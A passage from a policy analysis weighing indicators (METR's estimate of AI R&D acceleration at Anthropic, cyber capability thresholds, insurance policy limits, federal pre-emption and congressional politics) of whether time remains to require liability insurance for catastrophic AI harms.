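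Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also warned that its measure may exaggerate real progress because it relies on tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the estimate could prove too low if Anthropic automates more of its research.

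Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. Anthropic employees said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

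In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws a much less alarming conclusion from data on real work at OpenAI and Google. He finds that the length of research tasks OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. He couldn't make the same comparison for Anthropic, which hasn't published data of similar quality.

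An earlier METR experiment also gave low readings. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 each on speeding up the training of a small language model. The best agents were cheaper than human researchers only for budgets up to about $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. However, the experiment was in July, and Anthropic has trained several stronger models since.

Both sides could be right. AI may be improving quickly at tasks with a clear test of success and more slowly at ordinary research, where people often disagree about what needs doing. For insurance, the tasks with a clear test may matter more than Naam's argument suggests, because breaking into a network is one of them.

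The capability thresholds that developers set for themselves are another indicator. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cyber capability in February 2026. Seven months later, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the next level, "Critical". These thresholds are limited as indicators because OpenAI wrote them and decides when a model has crossed them, and because each one provides a warning only the first time it is crossed.

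### The indicators compared

In the table, leading indicators tend to change before an opportunity closes, and lagging indicators tend to change afterwards. The closing thresholds are judgments, and no government or insurer has adopted them.

| Indicator and what it measures | Latest reading | What would count as closing | How it can mislead | Timing and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task horizon: length of task AI can complete | About 12 hours in February 2026; newer models are harder to measure | 40 hours on realistic work | Tests favour tidy tasks | Leads; outside tests |
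| Automation of AI research: how much AI speeds up AI development | Progress about twice as fast at Anthropic, mostly because of AI | Three times as fast for six months | One company, with key evidence redacted | Leads; company data that METR reviewed |
| Cyber thresholds: hacking ability | OpenAI's "Critical" level, September 2026 | Already crossed for major cyberattacks | The developer sets and applies the test | Leads; company's own report |
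| Policy limits: the most an insurer would pay | $25–50m for specialist policies; $300m reported for OpenAI | No written offer near $2bn by the end of 2027 | Hidden caps, captives and bargaining | Lags; sellers and press reports |
| Cover compared with plausible loss | 0.3% of a $100bn loss | No increase by the end of 2027 | The loss is a guess | Lags; sellers' estimates |
| Liability shields: claims that victims can't bring | No federal AI shield enacted | A shield for catastrophic harm to strangers | A narrow shield may do little damage | Leads; public record |
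| Pre-emption: limits on state law | No federal AI statute | A ban on state requirements with no federal substitute | Threats can deter states without a statute | Leads; public record |
| Legislative calendar: time left to pass a bill | New Congress in January 2027 | No insurance text by mid-2027 | An accident can change priorities | Leads; public record |
| Lobbying: pressure on legislators | Hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, by Butler's account | Sponsors drop a bill after a campaign against them | Companies may spend more when a bill is likely to pass | Leads; disclosures and opponents' estimates |
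| Public attention: pressure from voters | More than half of voters weighed AI and data centres heavily | Attention fades before a bill reaches a vote | Voters may care about other AI problems | Lags incidents, leads votes; polls |

Low policy limits are weak evidence that the supply deadline has passed, because new sellers may appear once a law sets a date, as they did for oil tankers. High limits can also overstate the cover available for AI losses. Allen reports that some insurers still cover these losses but cap them at a small fraction of the policy's overall limit, so a $50 million policy might pay only $2 million on an AI claim. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly explored captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. These could add billions of dollars of apparent cover without any outside insurer bearing a loss.

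The ratio of cover to loss depends mostly on which loss someone chooses. OpenAI's reported $300 million in cover is 30% of a $1 billion loss but only 0.06% of a $500 billion one. Fixing the loss and tracking whether cover grows is more informative.

### Reading the political signs

States would find it much harder to act if a federal law overrode their rules without replacing them with liability or insurance requirements. In March the White House asked Congress for something close to this. Its framework would stop states from regulating AI development or penalising developers when someone else uses their product unlawfully, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

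The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June was narrower. For three years, it would have frozen state laws on how developers build AI, and then it would have expired automatically, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If a similar freeze began in January 2027 and courts applied it to insurance, a state could act again in January 2030 and cover would begin in mid-2032, only a few months before the Metaculus date. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

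Delay in Congress can also help the states. They enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, according to a CCIA count reported by Broadband Breakfast. In May, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argued that pre-emption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep adopting their own laws (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands*, 2026). The political deadline for a state insurance requirement may therefore be moving further away while Congress does nothing.

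A developer's support for regulation is hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. The bill it pitched to Congress in October would override some state laws, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The two positions are consistent if the bill is strong enough, but a legislator who looked only at Anthropic's support for regulation would miss that the bill limits the states.

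The president may matter more to a federal requirement than the committee timetable does. In September Trump suggested he wouldn't sign a bill setting new AI rules, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). If he keeps to that and Congress can't override him, a federal law could pass no earlier than January 2029, under the next president, and insurance cover would begin in mid-2031. That would be in time for the Metaculus date but years too late for the AI Futures forecasts.

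Public attention is the most disputed sign. In October 2025 Dean Ball and the policy writer Anton Leicht urged AI safety advocates to agree a deal on pre-emption quickly. Leicht expected concern about child safety and jobs to crowd out concern about catastrophes, and industry money to weaken the advocates further. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* replied that the advocates' position was stronger than it looked. It also said there was little evidence that similar spending by the cryptocurrency industry had swung elections.

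The Democratic victories a year later support Transformer's view that advocates had time to wait. But the exit poll combined AI with data centres, so it doesn't show how many voters were thinking about catastrophes rather than their electricity bills. Leicht may still be right about which AI issues Congress will spend time on.

### Signs that a window is reopening

Some Republicans have become more open to federal rules. In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Sen. Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democratic Sen. Amy Klobuchar over a "duty of care" under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, Ya Libnan reports. Such a duty could give courts and insurers a clearer idea of what counts as reasonable care, though it wouldn't necessarily let victims sue.

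David Sacks, a member of a new White House task force on AI, has also suggested that insurers might in some cases deny cover to executives over a safety problem reported internally under the voluntary White House accord, according to Hindustan Times. These policies protect directors, so denying cover would do little for victims, but someone close to the administration has now publicly proposed using insurers to enforce a safety commitment.

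Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November and that it already has more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to assess the causes of AI incidents, inform Congress's response and help write bills. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for AI liability rules. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill on safety protocols and incident reporting that he withdrew earlier in 2026.

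These developments make an AI law more likely, but published accounts of them don't mention compulsory insurance. According to an October legal commentary on Mondaq, the competing proposals in Congress were unlikely to advance soon, though it appeared before the elections. A bill that set a minimum policy limit would be much stronger evidence of an opening for compulsory insurance.

### Whether anyone would notice in time

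The METR study offers a rough test of whether outsiders can see the hazard deadline approaching. Anthropic's progress sped up from about October 2025. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the company's August 2026 risk report understated the acceleration. METR published its own estimate on 5 November, more than a year after the change began.

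Part of the problem was that Anthropic had not yet released the most informative models. It finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anyone who looked only at public models could have argued that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate, as thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

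Forecasters who follow the subject closely were surprised too. In August the AI Futures Project wrote that its timelines had shortened only slightly. Three months later, one of its forecasters, Eli Lifland, moved his median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. thezvi thinks such forecasters should have changed their minds sooner, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration themselves.

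AI developers' own statements are a poor indicator that time to act is running out, because the companies have a great deal at stake. A developer preparing to sell shares, for example, has reasons to sound both advanced and safe. In March 2025 Anthropic predicted AI that could match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treated that forecast sceptically.

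Observers can also mistake a pause for extra time to act. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, but thezvi notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by 26 November. Anyone who had postponed the hazard deadline in October would have had to bring it forward again within weeks.

Actual damage is an even later signal. Baker Botts wrote in November that, judging from the leading laboratories' recent disclosures, no AI incident had caused more than $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. A legislature that waits for such an incident will be writing its law after the first catastrophe.

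Some political deadlines are easier to see, because elections and the expiry of terrorism insurance have fixed dates. But an accident can restore support for a law that seemed to have no chance, so nobody can be sure a political deadline is final.

If Congress had required insurance the day METR published its findings, with a 30-month lead time, coverage would have begun in May 2029, about three and a half years after Anthropic's progress began to accelerate. Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act could let outsiders learn of such changes sooner. According to Lau and colleagues, it would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.
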